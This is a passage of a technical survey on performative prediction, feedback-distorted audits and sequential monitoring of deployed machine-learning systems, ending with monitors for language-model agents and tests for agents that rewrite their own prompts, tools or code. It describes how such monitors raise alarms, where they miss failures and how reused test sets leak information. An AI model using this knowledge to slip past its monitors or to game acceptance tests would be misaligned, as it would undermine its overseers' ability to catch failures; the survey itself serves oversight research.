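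*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a developer who treats human labels as the truth measures only how often the judge agrees with the annotator. Recovering the judge's real accuracy requires the further assumption that its mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, both among answers that are truly right and among those that are truly wrong. This assumption is doubtful for subtle security flaws, which both are likely to miss. When both miss one, the audit records the flawed answer as correct and counts the judge as right.

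## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

An audit compares a system's answer with the right one. For a forecast, the right answer is what happens next, which people may already have changed by acting on the forecast. For example, charging risky borrowers high interest rates can push them into default, while treating high-risk patients makes a bad outcome less likely. More labels don't solve this problem, because every label records what happened under the model in use at the time.

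Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying it. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed, but here it changes with θ, and the developer usually doesn't know how.

### Stable and optimal models

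The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A developer can look for a stable model by retraining, but finding an optimal one requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

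Suppose a clinic predicts a single risk p for a group of similar patients, and staff treat more of them when p is higher. The share of patients who have a heart attack is 0.30 − 0.5p. Without a model nobody gets the treatment and the rate is 0.30, so the first model predicts 0.30. Staff then treat more patients, and the rate drops to 0.15. The retrained model predicts 0.15, staff treat fewer patients, and the rate climbs to 0.225. The next predictions are 0.225, 0.1875 and 0.206. Each is half as far from 0.20 as the one before, so the predictions settle at 0.20, where the prediction equals the rate it produces because 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

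Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves, in earth mover's distance, per unit of change in the parameters θ. This distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The loss has minimum curvature γ, and β limits how fast its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the clinic example, ε is 0.5 and β equals γ because the loss is squared error, so the distance halves each round.

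If the rate were 0.30 − p, the factor would be 1, and the predictions would alternate between 0.30 and 0 forever, although a prediction of 0.15 would be stable. With a strict treatment rule, there may be no stable prediction at all. If staff treat everyone when the prediction is at least 0.25 and nobody otherwise, and treatment cuts the rate from 0.30 to 0.15, then a prediction of 0.30 produces a rate of 0.15, and a prediction of 0.15 produces a rate of 0.30.

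Stable and optimal predictions also differ in the original clinic:

| Prediction | Heart attack rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (stable) | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| 0.275 (optimal) | 0.1625 | 0.149 |
| 0.30 (risk without treatment) | 0.15 | 0.150 |

The optimal prediction overstates the risk because a higher prediction triggers more treatment, which makes heart attacks rarer and so easier to predict. This reduces the squared error by more than the bias adds. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal models, but the bound is loose. In the clinic, it is 0.5, while the actual distance is 0.075. Neither the stable nor the optimal prediction is the best one for the patients, since squared error doesn't measure how many of them have heart attacks.

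### Why a calibrated model can be a poor guide to treatment

The stable model is calibrated because it predicts a 20% risk and 20% of patients have a heart attack. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, which is 30%. A doctor who mistakes the 20% for that risk may decide against treatment, and the patient then faces a 30% risk. A calibrated model can also predict 20% for two different patients, one whose risk would be 40% without treatment and another whose risk is 20% with or without it.

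*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers a model that predicts what would happen if it were not deployed. In the clinic, it predicts a heart attack risk of 0.30. This model doesn't minimise performative risk, but it is stable in the sense that re-estimating the risk without deployment, using data collected before and after deployment, gives about the same model. Comparing its predictions with outcomes would make it look badly wrong, because only 15% of patients have a heart attack once it is deployed.

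van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a related result. If a model is calibrated both on the data from before deployment and on the data from after it, then for every group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference. The clinic's stable model is no counterexample, because it fits only the later data. So a model that was calibrated at first and then changes outcomes must lose its calibration, whether it helps patients or harms them.

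### Accurate predictions that do harm

Developers also judge medical models by how well they rank patients, usually with the AUC. For a survival model, the AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC can improve because the model is doing harm.

In the main example, a medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It keeps radiotherapy for those with the longest predicted survival, and it predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

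For example, suppose slow and fast tumours are equally common. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive six months. Without radiotherapy, survival stays at 60% for slow tumours but falls to 20% for fast ones. The new policy therefore raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71 while halving survival among patients with fast tumours.

The reverse also happens. A model that directs an effective drug to high-risk patients brings their risk closer to everyone else's, so its AUC falls as they get better. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw the model for that reason. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which change means harm, assuming a single yes-or-no feature, an unchanged mix of patients and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody:

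| New policy treats | Earlier policy treated | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

In their simulations of treatments that help on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The table is too simple for most hospitals, where doctors already treated some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen care-givers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients. A before-and-after comparison is cheaper, but other changes in care can distort it.

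### When treatment hides the outcome

A trial measures the benefit of deploying a model. A hospital also needs to know whether the model still works years later, and treatment makes that hard to check too. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses the example of an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Once doctors give the patient extra treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

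Treatment can make a correct model look wrong. Suppose the true risk under standard care is 40% and the model predicts 40%. If treatment halves the risk, the recorded event rate is 20%, and the model seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two. Treatment can also hide a real failure. Suppose the true risk in another group doubles from 20% to 40% while the model still predicts 20%. If doctors notice how ill these patients are and treat them all, the recorded event rate is again 20%, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. An alarm based on the observed event rate would therefore be false in the first case and miss the failure in the second.

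*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses the example of a model whose predictions of unplanned hospital readmissions may prompt staff to follow up with patients after discharge. The hospital must first define what it wants to monitor in causal terms, such as the risk of readmission without follow-up. That choice determines whether ordinary records are enough or the hospital needs an experiment.

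A hospital can use ordinary records to reweight the untreated patients by their chance of going untreated, but the usual conditions for reweighting often fail. If doctors skip treatment for flagged patients who look well at the bedside, and the records don't show this, the untreated patients are healthier than the rest and the estimate is too low. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the hospital has no untreated patients to reweight. Withholding treatment at random would solve both problems, but no hospital could justify that for suspected sepsis.

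### Performative risk control

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the predictive model fixed and adjusts only a threshold λ. In its credit example, software approves an application if the predicted probability of a serious payment failure is at most 1 − λ, and sends the rest to a person. A lower λ means fewer human checks. The loss is 1 when the software approves someone who later fails to pay, and 0 otherwise.

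1. Start at λ = 1, where the software approves practically nobody and the loss is zero.
2. Deploy the current threshold and collect the outcomes of n new cases.
3. For each lower threshold, compute the average loss it would have had on those cases. Add a margin for sampling error and a guard, τ × (current threshold − lower threshold), for the applicants' response.
4. Move to the lowest threshold at which this sum is at most α.
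5. Repeat until the threshold moves by less than a preset amount.

The sensitivity assumption is that when the deployed threshold changes by d, the distribution of losses (not of whole cases) at any given threshold shifts by at most γd in earth mover's distance. Here γ is a sensitivity, unlike the γ of Perdomo and colleagues. After the threshold moves by d, the loss on the old data is at most α − τd, and the applicants' response adds at most γd. If τ is at least γ, the total stays at or below α.

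With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every deployment. The final threshold also has a risk of at least α − Δα, where the user chooses Δα, so the method doesn't stop at a threshold that is far too conservative. If n is too small for the chosen Δα, the method returns the starting threshold.

The guard slows progress. Suppose α is 0.3, the margin is 0.035, τ is 1.4, the loss is 0.4 × (1 − λ), and applicants don't respond to the threshold. Without the guard, the threshold would move to 0.34 in the first step. With it, the threshold moves to 0.85, then 0.74, then 0.65, and each step needs a new batch of outcomes, which can take months or years to arrive for loans.

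Li and colleagues tested the method on a public credit dataset, using a subset in which about 43% of applicants had failed to pay. Simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 whenever that was enough to get automatic approval. With α = 0.3, Δα = 0.082, δ = 0.1 and 2,000 cases per round, γ was at most 1.38. Almost every run ended with a risk between 0.218 and 0.3, both at τ = 2 and at τ = 1, which is below the bound on γ. The failure rate passed 10% only somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2.

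The tolerance in this test was loose, since approving everyone would have produced a loss of only about 0.43. In the full dataset, only 6.4% of applicants failed to pay, so Li and colleagues limited the average of the worst 10% of losses instead. This required 10,000 cases per round and a guard ten times as large as γ.

The dataset includes an outcome for every applicant, even those a real lender would have rejected. This is a bigger gap between the experiment and practice, because step 3 lacks the labels it needs if human reviewers reject many of the applications they see.

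### How feedback multiplies errors

Risk control keeps the system safe on the way to its final threshold. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) aim instead for prediction sets that have the right coverage once retraining has settled. Their method retrains the model until it is nearly stable, stops updating it, and then calibrates on fresh cases collected under that model. A sensitivity constant, L, limits how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. If the final model is 0.04 away from the stable one and L is 0.5, coverage under the stable model's data is at most two percentage points below the target.

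Getting that close can take a lot of data. Suppose a lender's default rate is 0.10 + 0.5p, so the stable prediction is 0.20. If the lender overestimates the 0.10 by one point, the prediction settles at 0.22, two points too high. Feedback multiplies the error by 1/(1 − L). Halving an error takes four times the data, so the number of cases needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. In simulations, going by the fitted curve, bringing the shortfall in coverage below two points took about 200 cases without feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,290 at L = 0.7.

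Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every environment. This is a worst-case result, and the worst cases are self-fulfilling predictions. In the clinic, where a higher prediction lowers the rate, an error of one point in the 0.30 moves the stable prediction by only two thirds of a point. A developer who knows that feedback works in this direction can expect to need much less data than the formula implies.

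They also argue that performative risk control doesn't provide coverage in general. That is too strong, because Li and colleagues allow a loss that is 1 when a prediction set misses the truth and 0 otherwise, and controlling that loss is the same as controlling coverage. Li and colleagues' theorem does require the loss to change continuously with the threshold, so a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 must be smoothed first.

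Retraining on finite samples also passes errors from one round to the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, calculate confidence intervals that account for these errors, extending a paper of the same title by Li, Li and colleagues (2025). In the clinic, half of each round's error carries over with its sign reversed. If sampling adds variance s² each round, the total variance settles at s²/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33s². An interval that accounts only for the latest round's sampling error is 13% too narrow and covers the true value about 91% of the time instead of 95%.

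Gao and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulated loan market with strong feedback. After 20 rounds, intervals based on the latest round covered their target 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the full method. Intervals computed after one round of training covered the stable model only 4.4% of the time. In a third experiment, a small router learned whether to send each question to a language model's fast or slow mode, using labels that depended on its earlier choices. The feedback was weak and inherited errors hardly mattered, but single-round intervals still covered the stable router only 84.9% of the time.

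### Can a developer measure the sensitivity?

These guarantees depend on a limit on how strongly the world responds to the predictions, and the developer rarely knows that limit. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a large enough τ. In their experiment, they could calculate γ because they had written the rule that determined how applicants cheated.

A developer can measure how the data respond to a model by making small deliberate changes to the model. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend pilot deployments, and Gao and colleagues give a full procedure, in which the developer shifts each parameter slightly, collects data under each shifted version and estimates how the distribution changes. In the loan market with strong feedback, the true effect of a one-unit change in one model on the next was 0.57, and the estimate was typically off by 0.03. But the statistical model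 they fitted included the true form of the response, and a real lender couldn't count on theirs doing so.

Measuring the effect of a small change in the prediction takes many patients. Suppose the clinic shows a prediction of 0.20 for half its patients, chosen at random, and 0.25 for the other half, and the heart attack rates are 0.20 and 0.175. To estimate the slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, the clinic needs about 12,000 patients in each half. Showing 0.20 and 0.30 instead reduces this to about 2,900 in each half, but exposes patients to a larger change in care.

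The measurement is also local, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, whereas performative risk control needs a bound that holds across the whole range of thresholds. In their loan market, the share of high-risk borrowers rises at a rate of 16 per unit of θ at θ = 0.05 but less than 0.001 per unit at θ = 0.2, so a lender that experimented only around 0.2 would conclude that borrowers don't respond.

A pilot can miss the applicants' response for other reasons. Applicants may not bother to learn how to beat a rule that applies to one in twenty of them, but may do so once it applies to everyone. They may also need months to adapt. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution, which rules out slow learning and ordinary drift. Randomising between versions at the same time separates drift from feedback, but the pilot may still end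 before applicants have adapted.

Randomised changes therefore give a usable estimate of sensitivity near the current model, but not the bound that the theorems require. A cautious developer would take small steps, measure again after each one and go back if the observed risk exceeded α. The published version of performative risk control cannot go back, because its threshold can only fall or stay the same. If τ was too small and a deployment turns out to be unsafe, the algorithm stops and returns the unsafe threshold.

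## Monitoring a deployed system without a fixed end date

A developer who takes small steps and measures the risk after each one is repeating the same test, and so is any team that monitors an error rate for as long as a system is in use. Ordinary significance tests aren't designed to be repeated this way, and a team that repeats one for long enough will get a false alarm.

### Why repeated tests eventually fail

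An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team collects a fixed number of cases and tests once. If the team instead tests after every batch, using all the data so far, and acts on the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19% with ten equally spaced tests and about 37% with 100.

The chance of at least one significant result keeps rising towards 100%. Each time the data grow a hundredfold, the old cases make up only 1% of the total, so the new result is almost independent of the old one and has its own 5% chance of being significant. If the system runs forever, this happens infinitely many times.

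In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the problem with confidence bounds designed to fail 10% of the time. The bounds met that target when checked once, but when they were updated as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among the checks restored the guarantee but made the bounds much looser, because this correction does not account for how much data successive checks share.

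### A gambler who can't expect to profit

A better approach is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that something is wrong. The terms of each bet are set before the next case arrives and are fair if nothing is wrong. The gambler can't borrow, so their wealth never falls below zero. If the gambler gets rich, that is evidence of a problem.

In the earlier bug-report example, the error rate among automated cases rose from 4% to 12%. Suppose an auditor checks randomly chosen cases, and the gambler's wealth triples when a case is wrong and is multiplied by 0.88/0.96, or about 0.917, when it is right. At an error rate of 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 3 + 0.96 × 0.917 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. At 12%, wealth typically grows by almost 6% per audited case and reaches 20 after about 60 of them.

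A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The gambler's wealth is a martingale when the error rate is exactly 4%. At lower error rates the gambler expects to lose money, but the argument below still holds. An e-process is a more general measure of evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) defines it as a sequence of non-negative values whose expectation, if nothing is wrong, is at most 1 at any stopping time. A stopping time is a moment chosen using only the data seen so far.

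The alarm rule is to stop when wealth reaches 1/α. It limits false alarms for the following reasons:

1. Let the gambler stop betting on reaching 1/α and keep the money. If nothing is wrong, expected wealth after any number of cases t is still at most 1.
2. In every run with an alarm by case t, the gambler holds at least 1/α. In all other runs, the gambler holds at least zero.
3. Expected wealth is therefore at least the probability of an alarm by case t, multiplied by 1/α. Since it is also at most 1, that probability is at most α.
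4. The limit is the same for every t, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20, and the team can check it as often as it likes.

In the audit example, the proof needs only that each audited case has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, given everything that happened before. It doesn't require exchangeability, so the test stays valid even when earlier outputs influence later cases. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses the same principle to test whether a system's environment still matches a set of possible models. The paper uses a set because a single model learned from finite data is almost certainly a little wrong, and a long enough test would detect the error.

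### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale doesn't need a limit on the error rate. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far and turns the rank into a p-value, which is roughly the share of scores at least as high as the new one. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A gambler who expects unusually high scores can multiply wealth by 1.5 − p, where p is the p-value. A p-value of 0.1 raises wealth by 40%, one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%, and the average multiplier is 1 if nothing has changed. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses such martingales to decide when to retrain a model.

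The martingales are flawed because they test whether the data have changed, not whether the change matters. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the martingales' wealth behaved similarly under a slow drift that left the model's accuracy acceptable and one that seriously reduced it. They reliably detected only sharp drift. They also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because data that have all shifted in the same way are still exchangeable.

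Feedback makes misleading alarms more common. A system that chooses its own inputs breaks exchangeability by design, so an ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm even if the developer has already restored coverage by reweighting the calibration data.

### WATCH: weighted martingales

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, replace the equal shares in the p-value with the likelihood-ratio weights used in conformal prediction. The martingale then tests for changes that the weights don't explain. The method runs two martingales side by side:

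1. The main martingale starts with equal weights and monitors the model's prediction errors. The second monitors only the inputs.
2. When the second passes a set level, the software freezes the calibration set and trains a classifier to estimate how the inputs have shifted.
3. The classifier's weights then adjust both the prediction sets and the main martingale, and the software updates them with each new case.
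4. The alarm sounds if the main martingale still passes its limit.

The combination of results suggests a cause.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A mild input shift that the weights can correct |
| High | Alarm | An input shift too severe to correct |
| Low | Alarm | A change in how answers depend on inputs |

This diagnosis can be wrong when the inputs and their relationship to the outcome change at the same time. If a lender's higher rates drive away some applicants and push others into default, both martingales may rise, and WATCH would attribute the change to the inputs.

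Prinster and colleagues first tested a harmless shift in medical-spending data, towards younger and better-educated patients. The shift began after 500 of 3,000 cases. Coverage of the unweighted prediction sets rose, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm on average over 200 runs. The weighted method adapted to the shift, kept coverage at its target with narrower intervals, and raised no alarm.

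They then changed the relation between inputs and answers, which is usually harmful. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%. The last column shows Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks how often the weighted prediction sets miss the true answer.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Standard martingale | Direct risk tracking |
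|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

Weighting therefore slowed detection very little, and both martingales were more than three times as fast as direct tracking. On corrupted images of handwritten digits, weighting cut unnecessary alarms from an average of 25.4 to 7.3, while missed alarms rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.9. Results were similar for mild corruption on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In those tests, however, Prinster and colleagues had mixed corrupted images into the validation data to improve the weights, which a developer couldn't do for an unforeseen change.

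The theory is weaker than these results. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the guarantee held for any data distribution, given the right weights. A review of the theory with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 revealed a gap, and the corrected paper gives a three-case counterexample in which a gambler can expect to gain 8.3% on a bet even though nothing is wrong. The theorem now holds only if each new case does not depend on the order of the earlier cases, although it may depend on which cases they were. A model fine-tuned in stages can break that condition.

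The software also reuses one fixed calibration set, so a set that is unrepresentative by chance distorts every later p-value in the same direction. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly covers only the first case after adaptation begins, unless the calibration set is very large or each case gets a new one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in the guarantee for its own martingale and presents its false-alarm rates as measurements, not guarantees.

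WATCH is still the most relevant of these monitors for a system that selects its own inputs, because known selection probabilities could in principle supply the weights. The experiments didn't test this, since all of their shifts came from outside the system.

### The cost of a long quiet period

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, deal with the frozen reference set by charging a fee on every bet to cover the possible error in that set. With 1,000 reference cases and a standard 95% confidence band, a bet makes money only if the average p-value differs from one half by more than about 0.043. For α = 0.05, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75% rather than 5%, because the band itself may fail.

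The fee reduces the gambler's wealth before any change occurs, and the gambler has to win back that loss afterward. An earlier test of this type took a median of 24 cases to detect a shift of one standard deviation at the start of monitoring, but 216 when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases.

Liu and colleagues divide the initial money among many gamblers. A new gambler starts betting at each case, having held their share in cash until then. The shares must add up to one, so late starters get very little. The gambler who starts after 4,000 cases gets about 2.5 millionths of a unit and has to multiply it by about eight million to reach 20. This adds only a modest delay because wealth grows exponentially after a real change. When corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier test.

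They also prove that some delay of this kind is unavoidable for any test that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. Such a test must become more cautious with time, and its delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the quiet period. A team can avoid this growth by instead limiting how often false alarms occur. WATCH includes a version of this kind, designed to run for at least 20,000 cases on average before a false alarm. It detected the three harmful changes after 102 to 156 cases, compared with 116 to 190 for the stricter version. Accepting occasional false alarms for faster detection seems sensible if each one takes up an hour of someone's time, but not if it takes a hospital system offline.

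### Raising an alarm only for harm

The slower method in the WATCH comparison, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, has a more useful purpose, which is to detect when a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. It computes an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower bound on the average error rate since. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the team can check it after every case.

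This method does not raise an alarm for changes that do little damage. When Podkopaev and Ramdas added fog to photographs, only the thickest of three levels consistently reduced coverage enough to trigger an alarm. When they distorted images of digits, shifting the image reduced accuracy the most, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person.

When the error rate can vary, the method tracks its average since deployment, so a good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose a system has a 4% error rate over its first 10,000 cases and 12% afterwards, and the tolerance is two percentage points above 4%. Even if every case is labeled and there is no statistical uncertainty, the average passes 6% only after about 3,300 more cases, 400 of them wrong. The gambler in the audit example avoids this problem by testing each case against 4%, but can still lose wealth during a long quiet period.

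Risk tracking also needs labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed by combining them with a machine judge's labels, using prediction-powered inference. In the paper's test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. With one human label and 15 machine labels per step, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. This is a small improvement, and the test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most teams would accept.

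Methods that use no labels require assumptions about the model's errors that are hard to check. Zhang and colleagues tested a label-free method on images with increasing noise, and it never raised an alarm during the experiment, while their own method raised one about 160 steps after the risk passed its limit. Monitoring only the inputs, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids those assumptions but can't detect a change in outcomes when the inputs look the same.

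### Tests on language-model agents

*E-valuator* (2025) applies the gambling argument to single runs of an agent. A second model, the verifier, scores the work after each step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the gambler's wealth is the probability of the scores so far in failing runs divided by their probability in successful runs. An alarm that stops a run when the wealth reaches 1/α therefore stops at most a fraction α of the runs that would have succeeded.

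Suppose low scores occur at 60% of steps in failing runs and 20% in successful ones, independently at each step. A low score triples the wealth and any other score halves it, so three low scores at the start bring it to 27 and trigger an alarm at α = 0.05. A developer has to estimate the two probabilities from labelled runs. A second version sets its threshold from calibration runs, which gives a weaker guarantee that holds with high probability over the choice of those runs. With either version, retraining the agent can change its scores and make the old estimates wrong.

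*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) takes the simpler approach of setting an alarm threshold from healthy runs, but the false-alarm rate holds only if later healthy runs resemble the earlier ones.

*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) monitors the fine-tuning of language models by agents. Its e-process raised no false alarms in 36 correct runs and detected a severe labelling fault in 11 of the 12 runs that had one. The median alarm came at step 250 of 300, too late to save much computing time.

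The paper also points out that false alarms add up across runs. With a separate test at α = 0.05 for each of 30,000 agents, roughly the number Anthropic had running at once in August 2026, there could be 1,500 false alarms even if every agent worked properly.

### Slow deterioration

A small rise in errors can do more total damage than a large one because it takes much longer to detect. In the audit example, even the best bet against a rise from 4% to 6% takes about 700 audited cases, compared with 60 for a rise to 12%. If the auditor checks one case in 20, the smaller rise causes about 280 extra errors before the alarm and the larger one about 96.

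The gambler also has to choose the right bet. A bet that triples wealth for each error typically loses about 1.6% per audited case at an error rate of 6%, so the gambler would probably never detect the smaller rise. Splitting the money among several bets solves this with a modest drawback. With five equal shares, the best bet has to grow a hundredfold instead of twentyfold to trigger the alarm by itself. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* uses a mixture of five bets for this reason.

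### Labels that arrive late

Late labels delay the alarm, but it remains valid if the labels' order of arrival is unrelated to their values. Often the two are related. If users report broken code within a day but confirm working code only after a month, the error rate among the first labels will be much higher than the true rate. A team can avoid this bias by processing labels in the order of the original cases, but it then has to wait for the slowest label.

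The system may have changed by the time a label arrives. Cursor can update its coding agent so often that a label that takes a week may describe a version the company has since replaced more than 30 times.

Overlapping outcomes can cause false alarms. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that forecast 96 steps ahead, so the outcomes of two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values. In simulations where nothing changed, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the scoring rule was exactly right. A company that measures whether code survives for 30 days would have the same kind of overlap.

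Han and colleagues also found that when a model learns from its errors, its monitor can fail to detect a change. Their forecaster adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. A frozen copy is therefore useful as a reference. In this case, it also forecast better than the adaptive version in 29 of 30 comparisons under realistic delays.

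### When an alarm restarts the test

An alarm usually leads to a repair or retraining, and then to a new test. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm for each test separately. Over 20 retrainings, each followed by a new test at α = 0.05, there could be up to one false alarm on average.

A team can keep the total false-alarm budget at α by giving the j-th test a share of 6α/(π²j²), since these shares add up to α. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) uses this scheme for tests that restart during text generation. With α = 0.05, the wealth needed for an alarm is 33 in the first test and about 3,300 in the tenth. Detecting a rise in errors from 4% to 12% in the tenth test then takes about 155 audited cases instead of 60. For a system that retrains every week, limiting the frequency of false alarms is probably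 better than letting the monitor become steadily less sensitive.

Responding to an alarm can do harm. In experiments by Han and colleagues, an alarm reset part of the forecaster and made it learn faster for 50 steps. Some of the responses they tested made the forecasts diverge again, and others acted too often on clean data. A team should test what happens after a false alarm before letting software respond automatically.

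Restarting can also lower the standard. Suppose the team allows each version an error rate up to two percentage points higher than the previous version's. Four retrainings that each add 1.5 points would raise the rate from 4% to 10% without triggering an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can instead use an absolute limit, such as an error rate of 6%, which stays the same however often the team retrains the model.

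## Testing a system's changes to itself before they are adopted

A monitor detects a bad version only after people have started using it. A developer can also test each new version (the candidate) before it replaces the one in use (the incumbent). Such testing matters most for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or code. A false acceptance means adopting a candidate that isn't better than the incumbent, or one that is worse by more than a stated tolerance.

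Most self-improving agents use greedy acceptance, which scores the current version and the candidate on one test set and keeps the candidate if it scores higher. With a small test set and many rounds, this rule accepts many changes that don't help.

### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Suppose the test set has 40 cases, and the two versions get the same result on 30 of them. If the candidate is no better, it has an even chance of winning each of the other ten, and it scores higher overall 38% of the time. Over 30 rounds of such candidates, greedy acceptance would adopt about eleven, even with 40 new cases in every round. A candidate that wins only 40% of the disagreements is five percentage points worse, but it would still be adopted 17% of the time.

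New test cases need new labels, so developers tend to reuse old cases, and the scores then leak information about the test set. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows nothing about the subject could submit random answers and reverse them all if the score is below 50. Each set of answers would then be right on about 54% of the questions. After a hundred rounds, taking the majority answer to each question would give a score of about 79%, but the developer would still be right only half the time on new questions.

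Research on adaptive data analysis looks for ways to reuse a test set safely. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork and colleagues, describes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the developer only indirect access to the held-out cases. For each version of the system, it compares accuracy on the training data with accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they are far apart, it reports the held-out figure with random noise added and uses one unit of a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops reporting results.

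The noise provides differential privacy, meaning that it limits how much swapping any one held-out case can change the probability of any series of replies. A developer who can't learn much about individual cases can't tailor a model to them. The privacy parameter is 2B/(σn) for a budget of B, a noise setting of σ and n held-out cases. With B = 10, σ = 0.02 and 10,000 cases, it is 0.1, so a swap changes any probability by a factor of at most 1.11. With only 40 cases, the parameter is 25 and the limit rises to a factor of about 70 billion, which is too large to provide any protection.

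*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) aims to reduce the size of test sets. The developer learns only whether each version passed, so the candidates they might propose form a tree that splits in two after every test. Ten tests allow at most 1,023 candidates, so dividing a 5% error rate by 1,023 would be safe however the developer used the results. The paper looks for less conservative procedures, partly because successive versions share training data and tend to behave alike.

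### Bio-creep

Regulators of medical software face the same problem, but they may approve an update if it is not much worse than the approved version, since it could be cheaper or easier to use. Small losses can then add up over a series of updates, as with the four retrainings that raised an error rate from 4% to 10%. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), by Feng, Emerson and Simon, simulated policies for automatically approving updates to this kind of software. Bio-creep, a gradual loss of accuracy over repeated updates, occurred regularly under policies with no limit on their error rate. Two policies with such a limit controlled bio-creep and still approved beneficial updates at nearly the same rate.

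*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these online tests limit errors only if the data are independent draws from one distribution over the whole period. Hospitals often can't meet this condition, because patients change over the years and manufacturers may change how they produce updates after seeing which ones passed.

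### PACE: a separate test for each candidate

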